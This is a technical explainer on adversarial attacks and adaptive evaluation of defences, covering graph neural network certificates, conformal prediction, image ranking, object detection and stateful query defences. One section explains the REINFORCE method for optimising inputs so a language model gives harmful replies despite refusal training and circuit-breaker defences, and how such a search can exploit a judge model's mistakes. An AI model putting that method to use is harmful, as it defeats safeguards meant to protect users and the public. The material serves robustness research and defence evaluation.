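The guaranteed vote share depends only on the original vote share and rises with it, so a binary search can find the threshold above which a paper gets a certificate. An original share of 95% is too low, 97.5% is high enough because it guarantees 61%, and 96.25% is too low because it guarantees only 42%. Continuing the search gives a threshold of about 96.8%. The certified ratio is the proportion of papers whose original vote share is above this threshold.

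Gradients are no use here because the votes and the comparison with the threshold both change in jumps. A gradient-based attacker would have to design a smooth substitute for the whole procedure. EvA instead counts the nodes above the threshold and uses that count as its fitness.

EvA can remove a certificate without changing the prediction. Lowering the predicted class's vote share from 98% to 96% is enough, but the label changes only when another class gets more votes. This probably explains why the smoothed model's accuracy stayed the same in the experiments even though the certified ratio fell, so testing the model on held-out labelled papers would not reveal the attack.

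Certified accuracy is the share of papers with both a correct prediction and a certificate. EvA was used against the certified accuracy of a GPRGNN trained on CoraML graphs that PRBCD had attacked. This training should have made the model more robust, but with a 5% budget EvA still lowered its certified accuracy below the accuracy of a simple network that ignores links and so cannot be affected by changes to them.

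The attack reduces the number of certificates without disproving any. A 5% budget allows far more than the three deletions the certificates cover, and the altered graph gets its own valid certificates. Having fewer matters if, for example, people have to review every prediction without one. The attack is also easier to notice than the accuracy result suggests, because an operator could monitor the certified ratio without true labels and see it fall.

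*Turning Strengths Into Weaknesses* (Wang, 2023) uses certificates to design a better proxy loss, but still targets the predictions. It calculates how large a change each node's prediction can provably withstand, then directs existing attacks towards the nodes with the smallest values.

### Reusing random samples

Each candidate graph needs its own random variations, and each variation of CoraML requires a random draw for each of millions of pairs of papers. EvA avoids most of this work by generating variations of the clean graph once and storing them. For a candidate with 75 flips, it redraws only those 75 pairs in each stored variation. An added link remains with probability 0.6, and a deleted link reappears with probability 0.001. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also cut the population by a factor of ten, to about 100 candidates.

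The reused samples make the fitness a noisy estimate of the true objective, and a search that picks the best of many noisy estimates tends to pick ones whose errors favour the attack. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true certified ratio of 60%, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest estimate will be about 57.5% on average, so the attack will seem to have lowered the ratio by 2.5 points more than it has. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore use the shortcut only during the search, and compute the final graph's certified ratio with the full statistical procedure.

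### Breaking the guarantee of a prediction set

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a single label, and guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 80%. It works with any trained model but needs a calibration set of labelled examples that the model was not trained on.

Suppose there are nine calibration papers, and the model gives their true classes probabilities of 0.25, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. For an 80% guarantee, the threshold is a quantile of these calibration scores, here the second-lowest value, 0.40. A new paper's set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.40. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08 to three classes, the set contains the first two. If the probabilities are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, it contains only the first.

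Coverage is the share of test papers whose sets contain the true class. The guarantee requires the new paper and the calibration papers to be exchangeable, so that the new paper's true-class score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten scores. The set misses the true class only if that score is one of the two lowest, which has a probability of 20%.

When the inputs are separate images, changing a test image doesn't affect the calibration scores, so the threshold stays fixed. Lowering the probability of the image's true class then brings the attacker closer to the goal. In a graph, calibration and test papers influence each other through links, so a flip can change both the threshold and the test scores. For example, five test papers might have true-class probabilities of 0.85, 0.70, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.30.

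| Effect of the attack | Threshold | Coverage | Rise in cross-entropy per test paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 80% | 0 |
| Halves every calibration and test score | 0.20 | 80% | 0.69 |
| Raises the two lowest calibration scores to 0.52 and 0.58 | 0.55 | 40% | 0 |

An attacker maximising cross-entropy on the test papers would choose to halve every score, which leaves coverage unchanged. Raising the two calibration scores halves coverage without changing the test papers' scores. EvA recomputes the threshold and the coverage for each candidate, so its fitness includes both effects.

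The attacker doesn't know which papers the defender will use for calibration. EvA therefore calibrates on the entire pool of unlabelled papers, 60% of CoraML or about 1,690 papers, on the assumption that a random subset would have a similar threshold. ("Unlabelled" means that the model never sees their labels. The attacker still needs them to compute the threshold.)

On CoraML, coverage fell quickly as the budget grew, but more slowly when the GCN was adversarially trained. Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe this attack as the first on graph structure to break conformal prediction for inductive GNNs.

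They also used the average size of the prediction sets as the fitness, this time maximising it. If new links lower the two smallest calibration scores in the example to 0.05 and 0.08, the threshold drops to 0.08. The two sets described earlier then grow from two classes to three and from one class to two. Coverage can remain high under this attack, but a set with all seven of CoraML's subfields gives no information about which one is correct. EvA enlarged the sets of both the ordinary and the adversarially trained GCN.

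The bibliography ML Anthology lists three papers from 2024 and 2025 on making conformal prediction robust, all co-written by Soroush Zargarbashi, one of EvA's developers.

### Changing the order of search results

A shop's image search turns each picture into a point in space and ranks products by their distance from the customer's picture. In *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) altered the customer's picture so that the top products appeared in an order the attacker chose. A seller might do this to put its own product above a competitor's.

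When they had access to gradients, they used a proxy loss that adds up, for every pair of products in the wrong order, how much closer the wrong one is to the picture. A further term keeps the products near the top of the results. A real shop usually reveals neither gradients nor distances, and shows only the first $N$ results. For this case, Zhou and colleagues defined a score based on the visible order:

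$$\tau_S=\frac{\text{pairs in the wanted order}-\text{all other pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A pair counts against the attacker if it is in the wrong order or if either product is missing from the visible results. When all results are visible, $\tau_S$ equals Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings. If the attacker wants the order A, C, B and the shop shows A, B, C, two of the three pairs are in the wanted order, so $\tau_S$ is 1/3. If C disappears from the results, only the pair A and B counts in the attacker's favour, and $\tau_S$ drops to −1/3.

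The black-box attack optimises the true objective, because $\tau_S$ is the measure that Zhou and colleagues report. They call $\tau_S$ a surrogate because they designed it to approximate the loss used in their gradient-based attack, but that loss is the actual proxy. They chose a score that gives partial credit because some orders are impossible. For example, if three products lie on a straight line in the model's space, no picture can be closer to both outer products than to the middle one.

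Natural evolution strategies (NES) and SPSA generally did best of the five black-box methods compared, with 1,000 queries per picture. Both estimate gradients from queries. The table gives the average $\tau_S$ for attacks on the top five products in Stanford Online Products, a collection of product photos. The budget is the largest allowed change to any pixel value.

| Method | Visible results | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
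|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | All | 0.254 | 0.283 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| SPSA | All | 0.237 | 0.284 | 0.293 | 0.318 |
| NES | Top 5 | 0.185 | 0.139 | 0.076 | 0.030 |
| SPSA | Top 5 | 0.172 | 0.154 | 0.141 | 0.144 |

When only five results are visible, larger budgets make the attacks weaker. This must be a failure of the search, because every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 16/255. The likely cause is that the objective is flat once a product has left the visible results, since all its pairs then count against the attacker whether it is in sixth place or thousandth. With the largest budget and all results visible, NES moved the five products to an average rank of about 1,279, so it probably also pushes them out of view when only five are visible.

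Following the proxy's gradients often gave a better result on the true objective than black-box search. At a budget of 4/255 on the same collection, the gradient-based attack reached 0.448 and kept the five products at an average rank of 4.9, counting from zero. NES reached 0.283 with an average rank of 15.6. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the two attacks scored almost the same, 0.412 and 0.416, and NES kept the products closer to the top. On images, gradients also avoid the problem of fractional edges.

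Zhou and colleagues also attacked JD SnapShop, the image search of a large online retailer, with 100 queries per picture. For the top ten products, $\tau_S$ averaged 0.187, meaning about 59% of the pairs were in the order the attacker wanted, compared with 50% by chance. For the top 25, it averaged only 0.039, or 52%. The attack clearly worked on some pictures, with a best result of 0.822, but on average it had little effect on the order of longer lists.

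### Adding false boxes to an object detector

An object detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a label and a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps enough with the real object. The standard measure of a detector's performance is mean average precision (mAP). To compute it, the evaluator sorts the boxes in each class by confidence, finds the area under that class's precision-recall curve, and averages the areas over all classes.

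Making the detector mislabel a correct box may not lower mAP, since an overlapping box with the right label can take its place. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore attacks the correct boxes and protects the false ones at the same time. Its genetic algorithm doesn't need the target's gradients, but it still optimises a proxy, because its fitness function sums margins over the boxes instead of measuring mAP, the metric the paper reports. The sum gives both goals a fixed, equal weight, which combines them into a single objective despite the paper's title.

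The proxy can reward changes that have no effect on mAP. If an image contains one car and the correct box has the highest confidence, the average precision for cars is 1. One false car box with a higher confidence lowers it to 1/2, and two lower it to 1/3. False boxes with a lower confidence than the correct one don't affect average precision, but preserving them still improves the attack's fitness. An attacker could use mAP itself as the fitness, but it would change only when boxes switched places in the confidence ranking or became correct or false.

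Liang and colleagues tested the attack on six detectors, with a limit of 4,000 queries per image. On average, it left mAP about 12 percentage points lower than PRFA, an earlier black-box search that changes rectangles of the image. It used about 2,540 queries instead of 3,550. (The abstract says the attack reduces queries "by about 1000 times", but the results show a reduction of about 1,000 queries.)

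Little of this gain came from the new objective. Adding the false boxes to PRFA's objective lowered mAP from 0.31 to 0.27 on the detector GFL and from 0.31 to 0.28 on YOLOX, while the full attack lowered it to 0.16 and 0.23. The full attack starts from changes that a gradient-based attack found on other detectors. This made a large difference on GFL, where giving PRFA such a start lowered mAP to 0.21.

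A genetic algorithm that searched the whole image from the same starting point did worse than PRFA, at 0.25 on GFL and 0.42 on YOLOX. It became competitive only when Liang and colleagues restricted it to small random patches. An image has far more values to choose than a list of 75 edge flips, and the full attack used a population of only two.

### Scoring whole replies from a language model

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. Attacks that try to overcome this training usually maximise the probability of one fixed reply, typically the opening words of a compliant answer. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is a poor proxy. In one example, the chosen opening had a probability of more than 60%, yet the model continued with a harmless answer.

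A model can produce many different replies to the same input, and most harmful ones won't begin with the opening the attacker chose. Suppose input A produces that opening 60% of the time but a harmful reply only 1% of the time, while input B produces the opening 5% of the time and a harmful reply 30% of the time. An attacker who maximises the probability of the opening will choose A, even though B produces harmful replies far more often.

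Geisler and colleagues instead maximise the average score that a judge, itself a language model, gives to the replies. Let $P(y\mid x)$ be the probability of reply $y$ to input $x$, and let $R(y)$ be the judge's score for that reply. The objective is

$$J(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[R(y)\bigr]=\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,R(y).$$

If $R(y)$ is the true probability that the reply is harmful, $J(x)$ is the overall probability of a harmful reply. Treating the score of a given reply as fixed, the attacker can differentiate $J$ without differentiating the judge:

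$$\nabla_x J(x)=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_x P(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[R(y)\,\nabla_x\log P(y\mid x)\bigr].$$

This is the REINFORCE identity, from a 1992 reinforcement-learning method. It uses the same step as natural evolution strategies, $\nabla P=P\,\nabla\log P$. In practice, the attacker samples a few replies and moves the input to make the high-scoring ones more likely. Maximising the probability of a fixed reply is a special case in which the attacker always uses that reply as the sample and gives it a score of 1.

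The two methods need different access to the model. In natural evolution strategies, the attacker adds the random noise and knows its distribution, so they can compute the gradient of its log-density without the model. In REINFORCE, the randomness comes from the model's own choice of words, so computing $\nabla_x\log P(y\mid x)$ requires the model's gradients. The REINFORCE attack therefore optimises the true objective directly but isn't black-box. Words, like the edges in PRBCD, are also discrete, so the gradients describe fractional words that can't occur in a real input.

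Geisler and colleagues added the new objective to two existing gradient-based attacks. It roughly doubled the success rate on Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024. The success rate rose from 2% to 50% against a version with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its internal processing when it begins to produce harmful text. An evaluator who relied on the fixed reply would have concluded that the defence stopped almost every attack. The search method stayed the same, so the improvement comes from the objective. This is clearer evidence than the comparison of EvA with PRBCD.

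The attack only approximates this objective. It uses at most four replies per step, and not all of them are random samples, because at first nearly all random samples would be harmless and score equally low. It also scores only the first 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each reply during the search, while the final evaluation allows 512.

### Can an attacker simply swap the objective?

Akhondzadeh and colleagues say EvA extends automatically to new objectives, provided that the objective responds to small changes. EvA's certificate and conformal attacks support this, because only the fitness function had to change, apart from the use of less compute-intensive sampling. But the objectives differ in how much they guide the search. Coverage on CoraML's test papers has as few possible values as accuracy does. The total size of the prediction sets for those papers can take any of nearly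 2,000 values, so it separates candidates more finely.

A single node either has a certificate or doesn't, just as it is either classified correctly or not. The attacker could instead minimise the node's vote share, as EvA uses the tanh-margin to attack a single node's accuracy.

| Goal | What the attack optimises | What the evaluator reports | Uses the attacked model's gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|
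| Fewer certificates (Akhondzadeh and colleagues) | Certified ratio on reused samples | Certified ratio from the full procedure | No |
| Lower coverage (Akhondzadeh and colleagues) | Coverage with the whole pool as calibration set | Coverage with a random calibration set | No |
| New order of results (Zhou and colleagues) | $\tau_S$ | $\tau_S$ | No |
| Worse object detection (Liang and colleagues) | Margins summed over boxes | mAP | No, only those of other detectors |
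| Harmful replies (Geisler and colleagues) | Average judge score over a few replies | Success rate | Yes |

Unlike the other objectives in the table, a learned judge can make mistakes that the search exploits. Geisler and colleagues assume that the judge is well calibrated, so that 30% of the replies it scores at 0.3 are harmful. Even if this holds for ordinary replies, it may fail for the replies that a search finds. Suppose an input produces only harmless replies, but the judge wrongly scores half of them at 1 and the rest at 0. The input's average score is 0.5, so the search ranks it above an input with a 30% chance of a harmful reply. Such misjudged replies may be too rare in ordinary use to affect the judge's measured accuracy, but a search for high scores will favour them.

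Sampling more replies doesn't help, because the judge makes the same mistake each time. In the certificate attack, by contrast, fresh samples correct for lucky draws. An evaluator who uses the same judge for the search and the final measurement would count these harmless replies as successes and underestimate the model's robustness. People or an independent judge could catch many of these errors by checking the final replies, though another language model may share some of the first judge's mistakes.

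## Is a search on the true objective automatically an adaptive attack?

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the agreed threat model. If the defence then changes, the attack has to take the change into account. EvA's developers claim that a search adapts without redesign, because it only has to run the defended model and count the mistakes. This is true of the objective, but the search also depends on choices about which perturbations to try, and those choices can suit one defence and not another.

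Evaluators need adaptive attacks because a defence that stops existing attacks is fairly easy to build. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner circumvented ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and the 2018 paper broke seven of the nine defences it studied. Developers responded by trying to attack their own defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. They still broke all thirteen recent defences they examined, most of which had passed an adaptive evaluation by their own developers.

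### What the claim covers

Akhondzadeh and colleagues write that black-box access to the objective makes EvA adaptive. This claim combines two points: that every candidate runs through the whole defence, including any components without a gradient, and that the attacker doesn't have to rederive anything when the defence changes.

Jaccard-GCN, a well-known graph defence, shows why this is useful. Before classifying, it compares the words of each pair of linked papers and deletes the link if the overlap is too small. If EvA adds a link between two papers with no words in common, the filter deletes it, so accuracy stays the same and the candidate's fitness doesn't improve. A link between two similar papers passes the filter and may cause a mistake, so candidates that contain it survive. EvA comes to favour such links even if the attacker doesn't know about the filter, and the same code would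 run unchanged against a different filter.

An attack computed on an undefended GCN would have no such feedback. It could use most of its budget on links that the filter deletes, and Jaccard-GCN would then look robust.

### What a gradient attack has to do instead

A filter or a rounding step has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it blocks the gradient. The 2018 paper's solution is BPDA (Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation). Suppose a defence applies a step $g$ to the input and passes the result to a classifier with loss $L$. The attacker finds a differentiable function $h$ that is close to $g$ and uses

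$$\nabla_x L(g(x))\;\approx\;J_h(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)},$$

where $J_h$ is the matrix of slopes of $h$. The forward pass uses the real step $g$, and only the backward pass uses the substitute. When the step merely cleans up an image, so that its output is close to its input, the attacker can often take $h(x)=x$. Then $J_h$ is the identity matrix, and the gradient passes through as if the step weren't there.

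Suppose a defence rounds a pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1 and passes the rounded value $z$ to a classifier with margin $z^2-0.2$. A pixel of 0.52 rounds to 0.5, which gives a margin of 0.05 and a correct prediction. The margin's slope at 0.5 is 1, but the rounding's slope is 0, so by the chain rule the gradient is 0 and an ordinary gradient attack leaves the pixel unchanged. BPDA replaces the rounding's slope with 1 and lowers the pixel. In steps of 0.03, the pixel goes to 0.49, 0.46 and 0.43. The last value rounds to 0.4, which gives a margin of −0.04 and a wrong prediction.

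With a budget of 0.1, a search could draw pixel values at random between 0.42 and 0.62. Every value below 0.45 causes a mistake, so each draw has a 15% chance of success, and the attacker doesn't have to consider the rounding.

BPDA works only if the substitute resembles the real step. Tramèr and colleagues warn against using it for arbitrary non-differentiable functions, and finding a good substitute can take real work. SVD-GCN, for example, replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation, which keeps the broad pattern of links and discards much of the detail. The gradients of this operation are very unstable. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, therefore used the substitution

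$$\text{LRA}(A+\delta A)\;\rightarrow\;\text{LRA}(A)+\delta A\circ W(A),$$

where LRA is the low-rank approximation, $\delta A$ contains the attacker's changes, and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. The weight $W(A)$ for each possible edge estimates how well that edge fits the main pattern of the graph, and so how likely it is to survive the approximation. The resulting attack cut accuracy on CoraML to below 24% with a budget of only 2%.

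Developing a first working attack took about three days for SVD-GCN and half an hour for Jaccard-GCN, whereas EvA could run on either defence straight away. But the work on SVD-GCN also produced $W(A)$, a guide to which edges are worth trying. EvA would have to find those edges by trial and error.

### Why Tramèr and colleagues reject automation

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They argue that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. The argument applies to a genetic algorithm as much as to gradient descent. They also had some evidence from AutoAttack, which its developers had tested on four of the thirteen defences in Tramèr's study. It succeeded only partially on two of the four, which the hand-designed attacks broke completely.

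At least two of the thirteen defences had already faced attacks that need no gradients from the defended model. One was k-Winners-Take-All, which deliberately destroys a network's gradients by keeping only the largest activations in each layer. Its developers tested it with transfer attacks from an independently trained copy, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues point out that such attacks are often weak even when both networks have the same architecture. Nobody had run a score-based or label-only attack on the defence itself. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked it directly, averaging over many random points around each image, the adversarially trained version's accuracy fell to 0.16%, against a claimed 50%.

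The other was ME-Net, which drops random pixels from an image and reconstructs the image from the rest before classifying it. The ME-Net paper tested the defence against both the score-based attack of Uesato and colleagues and a label-only attack, and it held. Both attacks ran through the whole defence, but they were weakened by its randomness: ME-Net drops different pixels each time, so the same image can get different labels.

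Suppose one altered image fools a randomised model on 60% of runs and another fools it on 30%. An attacker who queries each image once ranks them correctly only 42% of the time. Otherwise, the results are tied or the worse image looks better. The attacker has to average over several runs, but the true objective doesn't determine how many.

Tramèr and colleagues showed how much averaging matters in a gradient-based attack on ME-Net. BPDA with a single random mask per step left the defence's accuracy at 35%, and averaging the gradient over 40 masks lowered it to 15%. For the adversarially trained version, the same change lowered accuracy from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that adversarial training achieves without ME-Net.

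### Their advice on choosing a loss

Tramèr and colleagues are much closer to EvA on the choice of objective. They ask for a consistent loss, one where a higher value always indicates a stronger attack. Several evaluations they studied used losses that could fail this test even with a perfect optimiser.

One of the defences gives each class its own detector and predicts the class whose detector scores highest. The developers attacked it by maximising the highest score among the wrong classes. For example, if the true class scores 3 and the best wrong class scores 1, the attack tries to raise the 1.

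| Change to the image | True class | Best wrong class | Developers' loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Right |
| Raises both scores | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Right |
| Brings the scores together | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Wrong |

The change that leaves the prediction intact scores better on the loss. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative to all the others until the model predicted it. They then raised the score further, because the defence also rejects images with low scores. This reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

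They also recommend keeping the loss simple and trying different optimisers on it, including score-based and label-only attacks when the loss is hard to differentiate. Counting mistakes on many inputs is as simple and consistent as a loss can be. But a consistent loss can still be flat, and it doesn't help an attacker decide what to try.

### A search that needed the right line

Another of the thirteen defences shows how much that decision can matter. Hu and colleagues (2019) built a detector that rejects an image if adding random noise changes the model's output too much or if an attack needs too many steps to change the label. Adversarial images close to the decision boundary tend to fail the noise check, while those far beyond it resist noise but take too many steps to change.

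The developers tested the detector with a loss made of four terms, two of which needed BPDA. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that anyone could optimise all four at once. Their own attack began by making an image $x'$ that the model misclassified with high confidence, using 100 steps of projected gradient descent. They then considered only the images on the line between the original $x$ and $x'$:

$$x_\alpha=\alpha x'+(1-\alpha)x,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

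This line often contains an image far enough past the boundary to resist noise but close enough to need few steps. To find it, the attack tried 1,000 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ and queried the defence to see whether each image passed both checks. This stage used no proxy. The search took several minutes per image and sometimes missed, because the right value could be below 0.0001 and the tested values were about 0.001 apart.

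They fixed this by reading the two checks separately. If an image fails only the noise check, it is too close to the boundary, and if it fails only the step check, it is too far away. A binary search can therefore narrow $\alpha$ to an interval smaller than 0.0001 in 14 halvings. If an image fails both checks, the attack starts again with a new $x'$. On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy to 0%, and the defence detected none of the images.

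Any black-box attack could have used the pass-or-fail result. Tramèr and colleagues succeeded because they understood this particular detector well enough to work out where to search and what a failure on each check meant.

### Graph defences under adaptive attacks

Graph researchers were slower to adopt adaptive attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories, chose seven popular ones before running any experiments, and designed attacks against each. For comparison, they also tested the defences in the usual way, by altering graphs to attack an ordinary GCN and then running the defended models on those graphs.

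They measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget. For attacks on many nodes, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores links. The adaptive attacks lowered this measure by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences were less robust than an undefended GCN.

The study has evidence for and against EvA's claim. Nettack, an older attack that needs no gradients, did badly against SVD-GCN because it wasted its budget on edges that the low-rank approximation removed. This doesn't count against searches in general, because Nettack ranks edges using a simplified linear GCN that doesn't include the defence. EvA would run the approximation for every candidate, so it would gain nothing from flips that the approximation removes.

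The most effective attack on single nodes was a search that tried every possible single edge flip on the defended model at each step and kept the best one. Gradient attacks rarely beat it. For attacks on many nodes at once, where EvA optimises accuracy, projected gradient descent was the strongest method against a fixed model, but Mujkanovic and colleagues didn't have a search like EvA to compare it with.

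The effective flips also differed between defences. Adding links to papers that already had many worked particularly well against SVD-GCN, while deleting links was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. When Mujkanovic and colleagues tested the graphs altered to attack one model on the other models, the attack made for a model was the strongest against it in 15 of 16 cases.

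### EvA on defended models

Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested EvA on adversarially trained models and on Soft-Median-GDC. For adversarial training, they attacked the training graph in every epoch with a 20% budget and trained the model on the altered graph. The table gives the GCN's accuracy on CoraML under each attack.

| Training | Budget of the test attack | PRBCD | EvA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 58.51% | 41.99% |
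| Against PRBCD | 10% | 64.06% | 49.11% |
| Ordinary | 15% | 52.67% | 37.65% |
| Against EvA | 15% | 60.43% | 44.91% |

Training against PRBCD improved accuracy under EvA by 7.1 points, slightly more than the 5.6 points gained under PRBCD itself, so the added robustness carried over to an attack the model hadn't trained on. EvA still lowered this model's accuracy about 15 points further than PRBCD did, nearly the same gap as on the ordinary GCN. Training against EvA improved accuracy under EvA by a similar 7.3 points at the 15% budget.

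For GPRGNN, training against EvA may even have been the least useful choice. Under an EvA attack with a 5% budget, accuracy was 60.85% after training against EvA, 62.85% after training against PRBCD, and 63.42% after training against LRBCD, the variant of PRBCD that limits new links per node. These differences are within the variation between splits.

These results confirm that EvA is a strong attack, but they provide little evidence about adaptivity. Adversarial training changes a model's parameters but not its structure. The trained GCN has no filter or rounding step, so PRBCD can follow its gradients as before. Both attacks in the table target the defended model directly.

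Soft-Median-GDC is a better test. It combines the values of a node's neighbours with a smooth version of the median, so a few extreme neighbours have little effect. Before that, it spreads each link's influence through the graph and keeps only the 64 strongest connections. This selection step isn't differentiable, though the rest of the model is.

EvA did considerably more damage to this model than PRBCD, but it needed a budget of at least 20% to push accuracy below that of a network that ignores links. About 5% was enough for many other models. Akhondzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the defence is inherently robust to some degree. They didn't test EvA on the other six defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues had broken. Testing it on SVD-GCN would be especially informative, because the hand-designed attack on that defence is very hard to match.

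### What the search still assumes

Soft-Median-GDC may also look robust to EvA partly because EvA rarely tries deleting links. EvA draws the flips for both its starting lists and its mutations from the roughly 750,000 pairs in CoraML that include a test paper. Only about 1,500 of those pairs are existing links, so roughly one random flip in 500 is a deletion. With a 5% budget, the 1,024 starting lists of 75 flips contain about 150 deletions in total. If the mutation rate of 1% applies to each entry, mutation adds fewer than 800 more over 500 generations. Many of the 1,500 possible deletions would therefore never appear in any candidate. This matters little for an ordinary GCN, where adding links works well, but deletions are particularly useful against Soft-Median-GDC.

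An attacker who knew this could make half of all mutations deletions. That might make the attack much stronger without changing the fitness function, and it would be an adaptation to the defence in the sense that Tramèr and colleagues mean.

Filters create a similar problem. *GPromptShield* (2026) explains that most graph defences rely on some property that distinguishes adversarial edges from original ones, and that an attacker can defeat them by using only edges with the right property. EvA doesn't impose this restriction by itself. Suppose a filter lets through 1% of random pairs. A random list of 75 flips then contains, on average, less than one flip that has any effect, and 47% of lists contain none. If EvA drew only pairs that pass the filter, all 75 flips would get through. EvA might eventually find a good list anyway, but an evaluator who stopped it after 500 generations could wrongly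 conclude that the model was robust when the search was just slow.

In some cases more time wouldn't help. A defence could check each test paper's links against its own reference list and those of the papers that cite it, and undo any change. Every flip that EvA's targeted mutation can propose touches a test paper, so the defence would undo them all. Accuracy would stay the same however long EvA ran, and the model would look perfectly robust. The model may still be easy to attack through new links between a test paper's neighbours and other papers outside the test set, which targeted mutation never proposes. EvA could find these flips if it used uniform mutation and drew its starting lists from the whole graph, but Akhondzadeh and colleagues dropped uniform mutation because it was weaker on undefended models.

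Defences that monitor queries provide the clearest measurements of how a fixed search compares with a tailored one. Black-box attacks usually send many slightly different versions of one input. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes how a stateful defence stores past queries and compares each new one with them. If a new query is too similar to a stored one, the defence rejects it or bans the account. Blacklight, one such defence, reduced the success rate of leading black-box attacks to as low as 0%.

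Feng (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, showed that six common black-box attacks failed against recent stateful defences because of how they chose their queries. His method uses some queries to learn how the defence judges similarity, then adjusts later ones to avoid rejection and still make progress. Adding it to the attacks raised their success rates from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, without changing their goals. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, responded with a defence that tracks how each query relates to earlier ones, and they report better results than previous stateful defences against both ordinary and adaptive attacks.

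This problem affects outsiders more than evaluators, who can run the model without the query store to check whether adversarial examples exist. But if the claim under test is that outsiders can't find them, the store is part of the defence and the attack has to deal with it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for language models, arguing that nobody should consider a defence robust if its developers tested it only on a fixed set of attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) also treats knowledge of the defence as separate from access to the model. Its adaptive attacker has only black-box access to the model but knows how each defence works and refines the attack separately for each one.

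## Can a defence that hides its gradients also mislead a search?

A defence can mislead a search by altering the model outputs that the search uses, usually the scores. Labels are harder to alter, because ordinary users need correct ones. Hiding the gradients doesn't affect a search, because a search never computes them.

### How a defence loses its gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three forms of gradient obfuscation, or gradient masking, in which a defence makes its gradients useless without making the model robust.

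Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step with no useful slope, such as rounding, or because of numerical errors. Attackers can work around this with BPDA, which substitutes the slope of a similar smooth function.

Defences that randomise the network or its input produce stochastic gradients. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next, so attackers usually average the gradient over many draws, which is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

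Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as those in some defences that run many rounds of optimisation on an image before classifying it. Over 100 rounds, a gradient multiplied by 0.8 each round shrinks to about $2\times10^{-10}$ of its original size, and one multiplied by 1.2 grows about 80 million times. An attacker can sometimes avoid the problem by searching only among inputs that the long computation would leave unchanged.

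With these remedies, the paper's gradient attacks broke seven defences, cutting accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of them and to 55% for the seventh.

### A finite step across a rounded pixel

The defence in the earlier example rounds a pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1 and passes the rounded value $z$ to a classifier with margin $z^2-0.2$. At a pixel value of 0.52, the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixel is zero. An attacker without gradients can instead estimate the slope by querying the model at $0.52+\delta$ and $0.52-\delta$ and dividing the difference between the two margins by $2\delta$.

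| δ | Rounded values | Margins | Estimated slope of the margin | Estimated slope of the 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.16 and 0.05 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 and −0.04 | 1.3 | −6.3 |

The classifier without rounding has a slope of 1.04 at this point, so the estimates from the two larger steps have the right direction and roughly the right size. The largest step also reaches a pixel value of 0.44, which the model misclassifies.

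The step has to be long enough, though. The attacker can get information from the margin only by crossing a rounding threshold, the nearest of which is 0.03 away, and from the label only by crossing the decision boundary, which is 0.07 away. A search with very small steps would fail for the same reason as the gradient.

### What SPSA found in 2018

Uesato and colleagues gave a name to the difference between how robust a model looks and how robust it is. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ when every input undergoes the worst change within the budget, and let $\hat L(\theta,f)$ be the average loss when a particular attack $f$ chooses the changes. The model's obscurity to that attack is

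$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta,f)=L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta,f).$$

A stronger attack gives a lower bound on the obscurity. If accuracy is 75% under the original attack and 10% under a stronger one, the obscurity to the original attack is at least 65 percentage points.

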